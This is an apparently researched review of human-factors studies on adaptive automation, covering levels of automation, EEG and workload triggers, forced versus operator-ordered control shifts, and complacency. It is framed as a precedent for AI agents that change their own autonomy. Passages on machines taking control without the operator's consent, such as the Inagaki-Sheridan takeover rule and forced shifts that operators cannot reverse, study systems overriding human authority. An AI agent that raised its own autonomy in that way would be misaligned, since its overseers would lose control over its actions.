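# Adaptive automation and adjustable autonomy as a precedent for AI that changes its own level of autonomy

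## What adaptive automation is and where the idea came from

In adaptive automation, the system itself initiates changes in its share of the work during operation. For example, a cockpit computer might take over a task when the pilot is overloaded and return it when the pressure drops. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have worked on such systems since the 1970s, mostly for aircraft, air traffic control and power plants, where an operator works with the machine and answers for the result. The research is relevant to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents choose for themselves when to act, when to ask and when to stop, which puts their users in something like the operator's position.

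### Fixed automation and its operator

In most automation, a designer decides once which tasks the machine does, and that division stays the same regardless of the operator or the conditions. The operator watches and steps in when something goes wrong.

Designers have often made that split with little thought for the person. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe the worst case in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator. Designers automate whatever is feasible and cost-effective, and the operator gets the rest by default. These leftover tasks may suit neither the operator's abilities nor their responsibility for safety. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

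*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) cites McDaniel's analysis of a critical function in a fighter cockpit that a machine performs well but not perfectly. A pilot who watches the machine continuously can intervene in about one second, but one who is busy with something else needs several seconds to notice the malfunction, work out what has failed, catch up with the state of the aircraft and choose a response. In many situations the aircraft would not survive the delay. So the pilot has to keep watching the machine, and the automation does not free his attention for other tasks.

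The same paper still credits automation with saving fuel, allowing flight in nearly all weather, and reducing airline cockpit crews from three people to two without significant extra work for those two. The complaint was about its effects on the operator, which researchers came to describe with two terms.

Workload is how much of the operator's mental capacity the task takes up. It depends on the person as well as the task, because training raises capacity in the long run and fatigue lowers it, as *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out. In one model that Parasuraman and colleagues discuss, workload depends jointly on how far off the goal seems, how long it takes to reach and how much effort that requires in the time available.

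Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This three-part definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who made the concept central to the field. A pilot can lose situation awareness while the aircraft is flying well. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish it from "system awareness", which is knowing what the automation can do and how it will behave in a given situation. Fixed automation can damage both. It can also cause complacency, in which operators check the machine less often than its real chance of failure warrants, and the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has been watching instead of working takes over slowly or poorly.

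### From adaptive aiding to adaptive automation

William Rouse, an American engineer, proposed in 1976 that the division of tasks between person and machine should change during the work. The next year he described a scheme for a person handling several tasks, in which the computer would take on tasks or give them up according to the operator's current workload. He called the idea adaptive aiding. Rouse later recalled, in a passage that Parasuraman and colleagues quote, that pilots' comments in 1974-75 "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found their comments positive, though still conservative. Between those dates, *Adaptive Aiding for Symbiotic Human-Computer Control*, by Morris, Rouse and Frey, set out a conceptual framework with parallel elements for operator and computer, and a laboratory task for testing whether the aiding helped.

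One reason for the proposal is that workload rises and falls during a flight, so help that is essential one minute may be useless the next. If the pilot flies by hand when the workload is moderate and hands over the function only when it peaks, he stays involved and keeps his skills. Another reason is that pilots differ. Designers of fixed automation have to aim at an average pilot, so an excellent pilot loses work he could easily handle.

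In the 1992 paper, written for the US Navy, Raja Parasuraman and his co-authors turned this into a theory of adaptive automation for tactical aircraft. They included the possibility that the system "could select its own level of automation" based on the operating environment and the pilot's performance. This possibility matters most for later comparisons. They acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and that their own design guidelines rested largely on "armchair" analysis.

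The Navy funded experiments on adaptive automation, and *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from that work. It defines adaptive automation as automation that can turn itself on or off "with or without the explicit consent" of the operator. One of the papers charts the ways to build such a system, with a plus sign where data suggested a benefit, a minus sign where they suggested harm, and a figure scratching its head where there were hardly any data.

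In 1996 Mark Scerbo, a psychologist at Old Dominion University, reviewed the theory of adaptive automation. He presented it as a way to match the level of automation more closely to the operator's needs at any given moment. In his review, as in most of the literature up to then, either the operator or the system could start a change in the level.

Later writers divided that broad category in two. They kept "adaptive" for automation that itself starts changes in its share of the work during operation, and used "adaptable" for automation whose share changes only when the operator orders it. *What to Automate* (2013) classes the ordinary aircraft autopilot as adaptable, since the pilot can adjust its level at any time. Scerbo's own group used the two words this way in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, which compares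 a system driven by the operator's brain signals with one that the operator switched by hand. Johnson (2025) still makes the same distinction.

Researchers in robotics and AI developed much the same idea under another name. In the 1970s, engineers of remote-controlled machines were already distinguishing between sharing control, where a person and a computer work on one task at the same time, and trading control, where one hands the task to the other. Once robots and software agents could make their own plans, their designers needed a term for systems whose freedom to act without a human can be raised or lowered during operation. In the late 1990s, they settled on "adjustable autonomy". The term applies whether the system or a human makes the change, so it covers both adaptive and adaptable systems.

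### Ten levels

The usual scale for describing how automated a system is comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table uses the later wording from the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

| Level | What the computer does |
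|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
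| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The steps between levels are not equal in size. At level 5 the system acts only if the operator approves, but at level 6 it acts unless he objects in time, so a distracted operator is no longer just an inconvenience and could be dangerous. From level 7 upward he has no say before the action. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what he hears about it afterwards, so that part of the scale measures his information rather than his authority.

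The National Research Council warned that its levels were qualitative and that readers should not treat them as a true measuring scale. Thomas Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

A bigger limitation is that the ten levels mostly describe one kind of work, choosing what to do. The Council's panel therefore added a scale for gathering and integrating information, and a two-way distinction for carrying out the action. Two years later, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. To choose the levels, the designer first considers the likely effect on human performance,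 then factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

### One conflict, four functions

Suppose two airliners are converging at the same altitude and an air traffic controller has to keep them apart. Most of the tools below appear in the Council's report.

The first job is acquiring information. Without automation, the controller scans all the traffic on the display and picks out the pair. A machine can highlight the two aircraft and grey out the rest, or remove the rest from the screen. If the job has shifted to the machine and its filter wrongly removes a third aircraft that would be in the way of an escape turn, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. When the job shifts back to the controller, all the traffic reappears and the controller has to search it again.

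The next function is analysis, in which a machine can take the position, heading and speed of two aircraft, compute the time until they meet and turn that into a priority score. Controllers working unaided have to project both tracks forward in their heads, and the Council lists such projections among the tasks where controllers are vulnerable to error. So there is a good case for automating analysis. But when the task returns to a controller who has been reading scores, he has no projection of his own and must build one while the aircraft converge.

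Then someone has to choose, for example between turning one aircraft and climbing the other. The ten levels apply directly to this choice. At level 4, the system might suggest a left turn for the northern aircraft, which the controller can ignore. If the system moves to level 6, the advice on the screen may look identical, but it will go to the pilot as an instruction unless the controller vetoes it in time. A controller who missed the shift would think it was still only a suggestion.

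The last function is carrying out the choice. The controller can speak the instruction over the radio or send it through a data link with a single input. Automating this function saves labour, and the decision can stay with the controller.

For a conflict like this one, the Council's reasoning favours a lot of automation early on and caution about automating the choice. The Council said that handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable consequences and low risk, whereas a pilot who is sent an instruction may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. It held that riskier tasks should stay at the lower levels of automated decision.

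The example also shows that "the machine took over" doesn't fully describe a shift. In the Navy programme's terms, a system can allocate a whole task to the machine, partition it between the machine and the operator, or transform it, for instance by letting the pilot speak a command he used to enter by hand. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), a thesis supervised by David Kaber, examined adaptive automation of the separate stages of information processing. To compare whole systems, researchers also use a combined measure called the degree of automation. It rises with the level of automation and as the machine takes part in later stages of the work, which run from gathering information to acting. O'Hara and Higgins define adaptive automation as a real-time change in this degree.

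### Does more automation mean less control?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the scale has misled a generation of designers and that his own earlier writing made the same mistake. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale puts human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line, so more of one has to mean less of the other. He makes the same objection to the six levels that the car industry uses for self-driving.

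His alternative has two axes, one for human control and one for automation. An airbag is high on automation and low on control because a human has no time to intervene. Playing the piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. He is interested in systems with high levels of each, such as surgical robots, whose automation gives surgeons more control by letting them make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

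Shneiderman considers the four-function model only a refinement that still has full automation as its underlying goal. That seems unfair, because Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens judge a design by its effect on human performance, and a low level of automation can do best on that test. Their model also accommodates much of what he wants. Suppose a machine finds every conflict and computes every closing time, and the controller then picks the resolution freely. The controller has a great deal of automation but keeps full authority over the choice. The four-function model can easily describe this system, which has no obvious place on a single scale.

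His objection still applies within each function, though. Each of the four has its own scale from manual to automatic, and the surgical robot does not fit on the scale for carrying out an action, because the machine's part in the cut and the surgeon's control over it increase together.

In adaptive automation, it matters who can change the level of automation, but neither the ten levels nor the four-function model includes this. For example, two controllers may both have systems at level 6 for choosing an action. One controller set that level a minute ago and can lower it again. The other's system moved to level 6 by itself when traffic built up, and he can't reverse the change. The first controller has more control than the second, yet both systems have the same level and the same four-function profile.

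## How a system decides when to shift control, and who may order it

In the example of the two controllers, one system moved itself to level 6 because traffic had built up. The rise in traffic was its trigger, the event or measurement that causes control to shift. Designers of adaptive automation have to choose a trigger and decide whether the system may shift control on its own when the trigger occurs or must wait for the operator's order.

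### Five kinds of trigger

Bailey and colleagues list five kinds, which go back to the 1992 theory of adaptive automation for aircraft.

| Trigger | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical events | A particular event, such as the appearance of a threat, causes the shift | Ignores how well the operator and the system are coping |
| Operator performance | Control shifts when the operator's results depart from what is expected | Needs a huge database of normal performance |
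| Physiological signals | Brain waves, heart rate or pupil size serve as a measure of workload | The signals are noisy and vary between people and settings |
| Models of the operator | A program estimates workload from current tasks, outside events and past behaviour | The estimate may fit a typical operator and not the one on duty |
| Combinations | The system uses two or more of the above | More settings to tune, and shifts that are harder for the operator to predict |

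Physiological signals have attracted a lot of research because an operator who mainly supervises presses few buttons, so his performance gives a computer little to measure, while his heart and brain produce signals all the time. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, add that brain waves can show too little engagement as well as overload, which had been designers' main worry.

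### The engagement index

A well-studied physiological trigger comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a computer can split the recording into frequency bands. As people become more engaged in a task, power generally rises in the beta band (13 to 22 cycles per second) and falls in the alpha band (8 to 13) and the theta band (4 to 8). The engagement index combines the three:

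engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

In practice the NASA researchers multiplied the ratio by 20, which gives values between about 2 and 20.

In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome compared this formula, beta/(alpha + theta), with several others by letting each one control the automation of a task. Under negative feedback, the computer took work from the operator when the index showed high engagement and gave it back when engagement fell, which should keep engagement near a middle level. Under positive feedback it did the reverse, which should push engagement to an extreme. If an index really measures engagement, the two settings should produce clearly different patterns of switching. Beta/(alpha + theta) did best on this test.

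Prinzel and colleagues later used the index in the following loop, shown here with negative feedback:

1. The participant sits quietly, first with eyes open and then with eyes closed, for five minutes each. The average index from this period becomes the personal baseline.
2. During the task, four electrodes record the EEG, and the computer discards stretches with large artefacts.
3. Every two seconds, the computer calculates the index over the previous 20 seconds.
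4. If the index is above the baseline, the computer takes over the task. If it is below, the participant gets the task back.
5. The change of role raises or lowers the participant's engagement, which alters the next readings, and the loop continues.

Pope's original system reacted to the slope of the index instead of its level, so it could take a task away from a drowsy operator just because he had become slightly less drowsy. Comparing the index with the operator's own baseline removed that fault. Researchers still use the index. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied it as a possible way to track situation awareness without freezing a simulation to ask questions.

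### Does the timing of the switches matter?

Any benefit from a loop like this might come from the switching itself, regardless of the operator's state. Earlier experiments had found that short periods of manual work improve performance even when they follow a fixed schedule.

Prinzel and colleagues tested this with 36 students in three groups of 12. They all used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a cross while counting high tones among low ones. In the adaptive group, each person's own EEG switched the tracking task between manual and automatic. Each member of the "yoked" group received the exact switches recorded from someone in the adaptive group, so the switches were unrelated to their own state. The third group got a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone did two 16-minute trials, one with negative feedback and one with positive, or with the matching schedules in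 the yoked and random groups.

Average tracking error was 8.55 in the adaptive group, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. On a standard workload questionnaire scored out of 100, the adaptive group averaged 64 and the other two groups each averaged about 88. These averages include the trial with the rule reversed, so they probably understate the benefit of the sensible version. The adaptive group under negative feedback tracked significantly better than any group in any other condition.

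The EEG also provided evidence about workload that didn't depend on participants' own ratings. About a third of a second after a rare tone, the brain produces a response called the P300, which shrinks when another task uses mental capacity. In the adaptive group under negative feedback, this response was at least twice as large as in any other condition. So the timing mattered in this experiment, although the groups were small and the tasks simple.

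Bailey and colleagues did not find the same result with a busier set of tasks. They had students do tracking, fuel management and failure monitoring at once, with extra gauges to remember, and again compared an adaptive group with a yoked one. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or in performance on any of the three tasks.

One possible reason is that Bailey's participants were under less strain. *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) cites an earlier experiment in which adaptive allocation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high. Yoked participants rated their workload at 88 in the NASA experiment but only 63 in Bailey's. "High engagement" also meant different things in the two experiments, because Bailey and colleagues took their baseline from a 20-minute practice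 session on the tasks, whereas the NASA baseline came from people sitting still.

Wilson and Russell (2007) reported a much bigger effect. They used physiological signals to detect high workload in people controlling simulated uncrewed aircraft, and performance improved by 50% when the system gave help at those moments. No group received help throughout, so the experiment supports helping overloaded operators but can't show that adaptive help is better than permanent help, which would be simpler to build.

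### When shifts do harm

With negative feedback, the NASA system switched the tracking task about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. Noise probably caused some of these switches. Suppose the baseline is 10 and successive readings are 10.1, 9.9, 10.2 and 9.8. The operator's state has hardly changed, but a rule that shifts control whenever the reading crosses the baseline would do so three times in six seconds.

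Even with a perfect sensor, a system with two modes and a single threshold would keep switching control back and forth. When the operator's engagement is high, the computer takes the task. Engagement then falls, and the computer hands the task back. Pope and colleagues wanted this regular oscillation because it was a sign that their index worked, but in a cockpit it would be a nuisance at best.

Each shift also takes attention, because the operator has to notice it, recall what he is now responsible for, and pick up a task partway through or let go of one. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) treated adaptive automation as a problem of task switching, in which a shift can distract an operator who is already busy. This is a problem for any trigger based on high workload, because it interrupts the operator when he has the least attention to spare.

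Two experiments that Prinzel and colleagues describe give some idea of the burden that frequent switching puts on operators. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) had six pilots work with automation that cycled on and off every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots tracked best with the 15-second cycle, and their workload did not differ between cycle lengths. Hadley and colleagues (1998) repeated the comparison with nine people and also found the best tracking at 15 seconds, but participants rated that condition as significantly harder work. Their P300 responses just after each switch were smaller and later, which fits the ratings. The participants seem to have tracked better by trying harder, and it isn't clear that anyone could keep that up for a whole flight.

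One remedy is to delay a shift until the reading has stayed on the same side of the threshold for a set time. With a ten-second delay, none of the four readings in the example above would have shifted control. Another remedy is a minimum holding time after each shift, during which control cannot shift again. With a holding time of 30 seconds, the NASA system could have made at most about 32 switches per trial instead of 69.

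With a ten-second delay, the operator gets no help during the first ten seconds of a real overload. A holding time can leave the task with the wrong party if conditions change just after a shift. Designers can also use two thresholds, one for taking work from the operator and a lower one for giving it back, so that readings that vary between them don't trigger a shift.

### Who gives the order

Rouse, who first proposed adaptive aiding, thought the aid itself would probably have to start shifts in control. He reasoned, in a 1988 passage that Prinzel and colleagues quote, that the person who needs help already has too much to do. Billings and Woods objected in 1994 that self-adapting automation was a potentially serious threat to the authority pilots need because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. Prinzel and colleagues name a change started by the automation as a factor in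 the 1994 wind-shear accident at Charlotte, North Carolina.

If Rouse is right, having to ask for help should add to the operator's work. In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let participants press a key to automate the tracking task for ten seconds whenever they wanted. Yoked participants received the same periods of automation but had no control over them.

Participants who controlled the automation with a key rated their workload at 73, against 60 for the yoked group, and made larger errors in fuel management. Both groups had the same amount of automation at the same moments, so the extra workload must have come from having to decide when to use it. To decide, participants had to watch their own performance as well as the tasks. Most of them automated tracking only about 7% of the time, even though they found the work hard.

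The people who pressed the key most often also had the largest tracking errors. Bailey and colleagues suggest that pressing it distracted them, but it is equally possible that people asked for help more often because they were struggling. The ten-second limit may also have hurt performance, because each request gave only a brief rest before another change of role.

The only significant difference between the key-press group and the brain-driven group from the researchers' first experiment was workload, which was 73 for the key-press group and 59 for the brain-driven group. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) studied operators supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Operator-ordered shifts again raised workload, but they also helped operators detect changes and made them more confident in their decisions.

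### The Army experiment

A US Army laboratory has since compared the two arrangements. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, the aviators simultaneously watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a target and managed fuel. Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks, one for each combination of two design choices.

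The system used a model of the operator's workload to decide when to shift control. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task states, and the system used these scores to estimate workload over the past ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system picked the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the system picked a task to return to the operator.

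In the voluntary condition, a switch on the screen changed colour to suggest the shift, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the system made the shift and the aviator could not reverse it. In half of the blocks, a panel displayed the workload estimate and the two lines as an explanation.

The aviators did better with voluntary shifts. The simulation paused at random moments to test whether they understood the situation, including which tasks the system had recently automated. The table gives their average scores, where 1 is perfect.

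| Comprehension score | Voluntary shifts | Forced shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| With explanation | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated if they had ordered the shift themselves. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust. But the automation was designed to score only about 80% on that task, so less checking was not necessarily good.

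Giving the order did not significantly change workload, unlike in Bailey's experiment, probably because Bailey's participants had to work out for themselves when they needed help, while the aviators only had to accept or reject a suggestion. Sheridan and Verplank's levels can describe the decision to shift. Bailey's key-press system was at level 1, because the human did all the deciding. The Army's voluntary system was at level 4, where the computer suggests one option, and its forced system was at level 7 or above. Neither experiment tested level 6, where a shift goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time.

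The findings on explanation are much harder to accept, and they don't justify removing explanations from a cockpit. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and hurt multitasking, and they recommend hiding it during busy phases of flight. But in the averages they report, multitasking efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it, and the aviators were also better at predicting what would happen next with the panel. The report's text states the opposite on both points. The aviators' own ratings of workload after each block stayed between about 60 and 62 in all four conditions.

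### Taking over when the operator does not respond

The Army aviators were alert enough to answer a suggestion, but a driver who has fallen asleep can't, and asking for his consent wastes the time left to brake. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeover for emergencies. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) accepted that humans should normally have the final authority, but used probability theory to show that a machine should sometimes take control without permission, particularly when the operator fails to respond to a hazard in time.

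A simple rule illustrates the reasoning. Let p be the chance that the operator will not act in time. If the machine waits, the expected cost is p × (cost of a missed hazard). If it takes over, it does so needlessly whenever the operator would have acted, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a needless takeover). Taking over is the cheaper choice when

p > (cost of a needless takeover) / (cost of a needless takeover + cost of a missed hazard)

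If a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a needless takeover, the machine should take over when the probability that the operator won't cope exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. It should therefore take over even when there is an 89% chance that the operator would have coped.

The calculation assumes that the hazard is real and that the takeover will work. If the sensors are right only half the time, the chance that a takeover is needed is half of p, and p has to exceed 0.2 before the machine should act. If the hazard is certain but the takeover succeeds only half the time, the threshold rises to about 0.18. Each second without a response makes it more likely that the operator will not act, but it also leaves less time for the takeover to work, so a system that waits to be sure may act too late.

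Under this rule, the machine's designer also has the authority to decide how to weigh a miss against a needless takeover. The designer may have set that ratio years earlier, and the operator may never learn it.

Operators may also disagree with a system's decision to take over. Itoh and Inagaki studied systems that protect drivers from steering into another car during a lane change. The version that overrode the driver worked best, but drivers liked it least. Drivers who dislike a system enough to switch it off lose its protection, so a designer has reason to count their annoyance as part of the harm of a needless takeover. If that makes a miss only four times as bad as a needless takeover, the threshold for intervening doubles to 0.2 and the machine intervenes less often.

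## Complacency, loss of awareness and whether shifting control prevents them

The operator has to catch an automated system's mistakes while it is in control, however it decides when to shift control. Complacency can keep the operator from noticing a failure. The out-of-the-loop problem, in which the operator loses track of what is going on, can keep them from taking over well once they have noticed it. An alarm that announced every failure would deal with complacency but not with this loss of awareness. Supporters of adaptive automation have hoped that handing work back to the operator from time to time would prevent both problems.

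### Why operators stop checking

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

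The computer's reliability never changed for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some members (87.5%) and 9 for the others (56.25%). For a second group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers predicted that people would form a fixed opinion of a machine that always performed the same way and stop questioning it.

Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the task by hand. Under automation, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed after the fourth block, while the detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

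Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants were much worse at detecting automation failures if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. But when they only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions, so the poor detection depended on other tasks competing for their attention.

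In 1992, the researchers were surprised to find that, within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. People with the worse computer had seven misses to catch every ten minutes instead of two, but were no more watchful.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. An operator with several tasks can't watch one of them all the time, so even an ideal monitor, who divides attention in the best possible way, will miss some failures. On their view, only someone who checks less often than the ideal monitor is complacent. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

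A participant in the 1992 experiment could have missed failures without being complacent. Each failure that the automation missed stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant had to look at the gauges about 60 times in a ten-minute block to be sure of catching them all. That is 30 looks per catch if the automation missed two failures in the block, and about nine if it missed seven. Suppose that catching a failure is worth 20 looks away from the other tasks. Then a participant with the less reliable automation should check every ten seconds, while one with the more reliable automation should not check at all and would miss both failures. The researchers also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, although they warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

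But if the constant group had a good reason to neglect the gauges, it should have done better on its other tasks. Its scores for tracking and fuel management were not significantly better than those of the variable group, which caught far more failures. Bagheri and Jamieson later built the kind of model needed to test the objection, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated. In their model, the best pattern of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. (The arithmetic above gives the same result if catching a failure is worth more than 30 looks.) When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty.

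Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and argued that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. This explanation removes most of the blame that Moray and Inagaki disliked but keeps the claim that monitoring gets worse.

### Taking over after a failure

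In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge) and then making it fail. After the failure, people took longer to make decisions, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who works out a route has to compare the alternatives and will probably remember why he rejected some, while someone who watches a program produce the route can follow every step and still remember much less. If this is right, telling operators to pay closer attention won't fully solve the problem, because they may already be looking at the right display.

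It is less clear which parts of the work an operator needs to do himself. Endsley and Kaber tested this with 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the execution of actions helped performance most while the system worked, but it made recovery worse when the system failed. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and went with higher situation awareness. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of passive processing, which implies that people who leave the choice to a machine should know less about the situation.

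O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2001 experiment in which Lorenz and colleagues gave students an aid for managing faults in an environmental control system. At its highest setting, the aid diagnosed the fault and repaired it unless the student overrode it within 45 seconds, which corresponds to level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At its lowest setting, it only guided the student's search for the fault. The aid failed on 10% of trials. Students who were used to the lowest setting coped more consistently with these failures, partly because the higher settings had changed how students gathered information.

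### Ten minutes of manual control

The main test of the proposed cure for complacency used a similar flight simulation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants do tracking and fuel management by hand for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the engines. They compared three arrangements:

| Group | What happened in the middle of the second session |
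|---|---|
| Model-based | Every participant monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes |
| Performance-based | A participant did so only if his detection of failures up to then had fallen short of a set standard |
| Control | The computer kept the task throughout |

All groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes under automation. When automation resumed after the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%, and it persisted in the following blocks.

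A 66% improvement on a low rate can still leave many failures undetected. An operator who caught 30% of them before would now catch about 50%. Cockpit designers would need another safeguard against the rest.

Both adaptive groups improved, so the experiment gives little reason to think the choice of trigger mattered. Detection was poor in every group, so most people in the performance-based group probably missed the standard and received the same ten minutes as everyone in the model-based group. A performance trigger would be more useful when operators vary widely in how well they monitor, because it would spare the good monitors an unnecessary change of role.

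It is also unclear why the manual period worked. It might have reminded participants what a malfunction looked like, or shown them that the engines needed watching. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simple neural network that reproduces the main findings, including basic complacency, the effect of varying reliability and the benefit of returning control at intervals. This suggests that ordinary learning from experience could explain complacency without any special attitude towards machines.

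The 1996 experiment tested only complacency, because it measured whether people noticed failures. Another experiment, in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, comes closer to testing the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one of them automated for ten minutes before taking it back. They repeated this sequence four times. The researchers found no significant loss of performance on the return to manual control, but each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. Participants also took the task back at the end of a block, when nothing had gone wrong, which is much easier than taking over in the middle of a failure.

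### Does the schedule protect awareness?

If passive watching erodes awareness, operators who get the task back more often should stay more aware. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, tested this by having participants eliminate moving targets on a screen while monitoring a gauge. The computer helped with the targets at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and participants worked by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

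The level of automation had the most influence on situation awareness and on performance in the target task. Low levels gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave higher awareness, but without better performance or lower workload. The share of time under automation mainly affected how hard people found the target task and how well they monitored the gauge. They monitored it better when the computer did more. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis on an experiment of the same design with 30 people, reports that the share of time had little effect on awareness or on the target task.

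A low level of automation gave the best results overall, and so did the longest periods of automation, but the low level was not the best one when the periods were longest. A designer therefore can't expect to get both benefits by choosing the level and the schedule separately.

These results suggest that shifting control can manage workload but won't by itself preserve awareness. The main limitation is that the shifts followed a fixed schedule, so the computer might have taken over when the operator was coping well and handed the task back when they were overloaded. A system that responded to the operator could do better, and O'Hara and Higgins don't count scheduled shifts as adaptive automation.

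Experiments with real triggers have given mixed results for awareness. O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulation by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) in which people supervised several uncrewed vehicles and got automated help only when the number of vehicles was high. Their situation awareness was better than with permanent help or none, although they detected no more targets. In a similar experiment by Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), awareness under rising task load was better with automation than without it, but adaptive automation had no clear advantage over fixed automation. The mixed results may be partly due to measurement, because many researchers did not specify whether they were testing awareness of the overall situation or of what the automation was doing.

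### The higher the tree

Christopher Wickens and several colleagues have a more general theory of how automation affects operators, which they call the lumberjack effect because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. A higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but performance suffers more when the machine fails.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of results, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 for performance in routine conditions, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Only nine experiments provided data on performance after a failure.

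The trade-off was sharpest in experiments that compared a system that chose an action with a less automated one that only analysed information. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, though that figure seems to come from only two of them. This result is consistent with the National Research Council's caution about automating air traffic controllers' choices, but not with Endsley and Kaber's 1999 finding that automating choices was associated with higher awareness.

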